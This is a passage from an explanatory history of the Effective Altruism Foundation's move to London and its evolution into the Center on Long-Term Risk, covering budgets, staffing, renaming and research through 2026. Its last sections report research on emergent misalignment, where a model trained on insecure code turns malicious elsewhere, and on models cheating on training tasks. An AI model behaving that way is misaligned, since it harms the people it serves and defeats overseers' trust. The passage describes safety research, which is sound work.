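In its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) attributed the growth of its budget after the move mainly to salaries, which it had raised because of London's living costs. Permanent employees could set their own pay within reasonable bounds. In a February 2022 job advertisement, CLR gave about £60,000 as a common salary in London. At the exchange rates CLR was using, that was about $80,000, slightly more than EAF had planned to spend per employee in 2019, including all overheads.

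The reserves fell from 18 months of spending at the end of 2018 to 15 months in November 2019 and about six and a half months in October 2020. Much of that fall came from hiring more people, which CLR wanted to do anyway. A funding shortfall then forced it to cut its 2023 budget significantly.

### The German-speaking countries after EAF

From 2012 to 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) and the associations before it built up the effective altruism movement in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. They supported student and local groups (eventually more than 30), ran four retreats for group leaders and published a German newsletter. EAF also counted more than 150 media appearances between 2014 and 2019.

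EAF was already handing this work over in December 2018, seven months before its decision to leave Berlin became public, so the move can hardly have caused the handover. More likely, both followed from its shift to s-risk research.

The German handover lasted into the second half of 2019, and EAF admitted it could have gone more smoothly. EAF also admitted that when it chose to focus on research, it had not realised how much its employees' daily work and responsibilities would change. It thought it could have made the transition easier for them.

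EAF's last big Swiss campaign ended around the time of the move. In 2016 it had launched a ballot initiative asking the city of Zurich to give a share of its budget to effective development charities. In November 2019, 70 percent of voters accepted a counterproposal that EAF considered favourable. The counterproposal raised the city's yearly spending on development cooperation from about $3 million to about $8 million, and the city was to allocate the money "based on the available scientific research on effectiveness and cost-effectiveness".

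EAF estimated that the campaign cost $25,000 in expenses and $190,000 worth of other work its staff could have done. It put the present value of the money raised at $20 million to $160 million, which is more than 90 times the cost even at the low end. Before any discounting, the low figure equals four years of the extra $5 million a year and the high figure equals 32 years, so the estimate probably depends largely on how long Zurich keeps paying.

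The initiative was one of EAF's clearest successes, but EAF had already decided to stop this kind of work. It planned to close the initiative in 2019 and lists no later initiative of its own. Its former project Sentience Politics continued to run ballot campaigns and in 2019 collected the 100,000 signatures needed for a national vote on factory farming.

EAF lost a smaller tie to the region in March 2020, when it gave up its academic advisory board after 15 months. The board's seven members included the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger. EAF gave no reason, but few of the members worked on the questions it was now asking about AI.

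After EAF left Berlin, the city's effective altruism community got a new meeting place. In May 2021 Effektiv Spenden, the donation platform that had taken over EAF's regranting, rented a 200-square-metre office there for a coworking space called TEAMWORK. People from Animal Charity Evaluators, Founders Pledge, the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other organisations worked there, many of them far from the rest of their teams. The office cost about €3,500 a month to run, plus €11,000 at the start, mostly for furniture, and Effektiv Spenden still had to subsidise it. One reader complained that it was 45 minutes by underground from Neukölln, and learned that a central office would cost at least three times as much.

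Berlin had enough people to fill a shared office less than two years after EAF left. But most of the organisations Effektiv Spenden named raise money, evaluate charities or run the movement, so a researcher on conflict between AI systems would probably have found few people there working on the same subject.

### From a research network to a research team

At the end of 2018, EAF did not think it could offer researchers a very good place to work, but wrote that universities, AI companies and other effective altruism organisations often could. It therefore planned to act as a global network and support people wherever they were. A year later it had an office in London and wanted to hire, which is the change in its research most closely connected with the move.

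The subject of the research was largely settled by then. Two of the three workshops in 2019 took place before the July announcement. The one in the San Francisco Bay Area lasted two and a half days, and its participants rated the content at 4.3 out of 5. They judged attending to be about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, though people who accept an invitation to a workshop are likely to view it favorably. Conversations at one of the three workshops later led Adrian Hutter, who worked for Google in Zurich, to develop a paper on learning in games between transparent opponents. EAF circulated nine internal papers but, as the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledged, fell short of its goals for research it could publish or share with peers.

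The workshops also helped EAF draw up its research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. One of the agenda's proposals for peaceful bargaining is the surrogate goal. Suppose a blackmailer can threaten the people an AI system is supposed to protect. The designers could make the system care just as much about a worthless object, such as a particular pebble, and respond to threats against it exactly as it would to threats against the people. If the pebble is also slightly easier to threaten, the blackmailer will choose it, and he will destroy only the pebble if the negotiation fails and he carries out his threat.

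CLR's best-known line of research goes back to the Berlin years. EAF was already planning work on surrogate goals in December 2018. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher there from 2016 to 2018, also developed some of the ideas behind a more general method, the safe Pareto improvement, a change in how AI systems bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as it would otherwise have been. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, both then at Duke University, published a paper on it in 2020.

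Jesse Clifton, the agenda's main author, joined part-time in 2019 while working on a doctorate in statistics at North Carolina State University. EAF hoped he would take over as lead researcher in mid-2020, and by March he was research director. EAF had filled its most important research post with someone studying in the United States, so a London office can't have been essential to recruiting him.

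### A new name

Two of the reasons for the name change in March 2020 came from the move to Britain. The term "institute", as in Foundational Research Institute, is protected there, and EAF was even easier to confuse with the Centre for Effective Altruism once both were in the same country.

The name change would probably have happened anyway. The Center on Long-Term Risk also found its research group's old name confusing and too grand for a small group, and had heard the same from others. The word "Institute" suggested that it mainly published academic papers, but it also made grants and advised people on their careers. EAF had chosen its own name for its work coordinating the German-speaking community, which it no longer did.

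The group had once campaigned in the streets of Basel, but it chose its new name with researchers in mind. Staff and supporters collected more than 600 ideas. The group left out the word "suffering" because academics tended to associate it with direct charity or activism, and put the aim of reducing suffering in the tagline and mission statement instead.

### Hiring and keeping staff

CLR grew quickly at first. In 2020 it hired six people for its research team, four of them as full-time researchers. By December it had about ten full-time-equivalent staff, and a year later about 14.

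At least four of the hires came from its first summer research fellowship, a three-month programme that received 67 applications and led to 11 offers. Another hire, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already received a grant from EAF. In 2021 applications for the fellowship rose to 79, and applications for permanent research posts rose from 48 to 64. Interest was growing, but CLR had also started a new programme and published its agenda, so these numbers don't show how much the move to London contributed.

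CLR did not say how many of the six moved to London, or how many of its remote researchers joined the office there, as EAF had expected. In 2022 it could sponsor British visas and preferred its staff to work in London, but it considered people who couldn't relocate. Its job advertisement listed full health care for permanent employees working from the United States, so CLR was at least open to having staff there.

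Keeping staff was harder. Jonas Vollmer, who had led the organisation through the move, left CLR in June 2020. The chief operating officer and a part-time operations analyst left the same year, and in 2021 CLR again reported losing "some key staff members". Employees' average answer to a monthly question about how much they enjoyed being part of CLR was 8.0 in 2019, 7.6 in 2020 and 7.7 in 2021, though few answered in 2021. The scores don't show that the move made people happier, but the pandemic could have hidden such an effect.

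### A London office in a pandemic

The team had worked in Primrose Hill for only a few months when Britain went into its first lockdown in March 2020. CLR ran no workshops that year. It decided against virtual ones because it lacked the capacity and thought they would not be valuable enough. It had also planned a talk at a conference in San Francisco, but the organisers cancelled the event.

Remote work continued after the first year. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Work with us (temporary archive)* states that CLR expected to open its offices by the summer and would otherwise "continue our arrangements for remote work". CLR added a similar warning to its advertisement as late as February 2022. Some people visited the office in 2021, but for most of its first two years CLR paid London salaries without the full benefit of having everyone in one place. Its rapid growth in 2020 is some evidence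 that it could recruit without that benefit.

### Collaborators near and far

EAF had also moved to be closer to researchers in London and Oxford. In the second half of 2020, CLR staff gave talks at seven organisations. Three were in those two cities: the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute. One was in Cambridge, and the other three, including OpenAI, were in the San Francisco Bay Area. In December, CLR was still unsure when it could travel to Oxford again, so it probably gave most of these talks online and could have given them from Berlin.

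The best example of a local connection came in 2021. CLR staff advised a new nonprofit, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, on its grants, and partly on their advice it committed $15 million to set up the Cooperative AI Foundation, which aims to build a research field around cooperation between AI systems. Three CLR employees formed a team to get the foundation started, and Lewis Hammond, a doctoral student at Oxford who had just been a CLR summer fellow, joined them. Hammond, Clifton and others later co-wrote a test of how well language models cooperate. In 2023 CLR also reported a travel grant that let an independent researcher spend time in London working with others in the field.

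But CLR's network extended far beyond southern England. The same nonprofit gave $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh for a laboratory on cooperative AI under Conitzer, Oesterheld's co-author. By early 2022 CLR was considering moving its office or opening a second one elsewhere. Two years later, *CLR Summer Research Fellowship 2024* offered fellows a desk alongside CLR's staff and mentors in either London or Berkeley.

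### The organisation in 2026

CLR is still in London but has left Primrose Hill. Its accounts for 2023 give an address in Perren Street, Kentish Town, and it later moved to a shared office building in Chiswell Street, near the City. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Privacy Policy* lists the newest registered office, a few streets away at 69 Wilson Street. Charity Commission figures suggest that CLR once invested heavily in premises. At the end of 2022, it held about £570,000 in assets for its own use, a category that includes offices and fittings. Two years later, it held less than £11,000.

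The staff is smaller than it was a few years ago. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reported 17 employees for 2024, which may include temporary ones. In late 2026, its *Team* page listed nine people, six of them researchers. Of the six people hired in 2020, only Maxime Riché was still listed. Three of the nine had first come as summer fellows, including managing director Tristan Cook and Anthony DiGiovanni, who leads the work on safe Pareto improvements.

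The decline followed changes in leadership. Clifton, by then executive director, stepped down in January 2025. Cook and Mia Taylor succeeded him as managing director and research director, but Taylor left in August. The Center on Long-Term Risk wrote in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) that departures had forced it to cut its community building back to the essentials. It took only four summer fellows that year, despite a record number of applications, because it wanted to mentor them well and hire only the strongest.

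About half of CLR's research agenda is new. It now studies the "personas" of language models, the characters they take on, and in particular how a model becomes malicious. Its staff worked on the original paper about emergent misalignment, which occurs when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also becomes malicious in unrelated conversations.

CLR also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, researchers add an instruction to produce the bad behaviour. The model learns to misbehave when told to, and does so less once the instruction is removed. Researchers at Anthropic found that the method also limits the damage when a model learns to cheat on its training tasks. This empirical work is very different from the philosophy of EAF's early years, but the reason for it is the same. CLR regards malicious AI systems as an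 especially likely source of extreme suffering.

The other half continues the older work on bargaining. In February 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) held a workshop on how AI companies could make safe Pareto improvements more likely, and in April it published a new agenda on the subject. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), a lack of staff was holding this work back, so CLR set up a four-week course for August to find more people who could do it.

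That course was online, but the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) asked the eight fellows in its *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* to live in London if they could. It offered them help with visas and paid them £4,925 a month. In June, CLR also began to appoint research affiliates, who work on their own projects with little supervision. One of the first four was a master's student at the University of Chicago.
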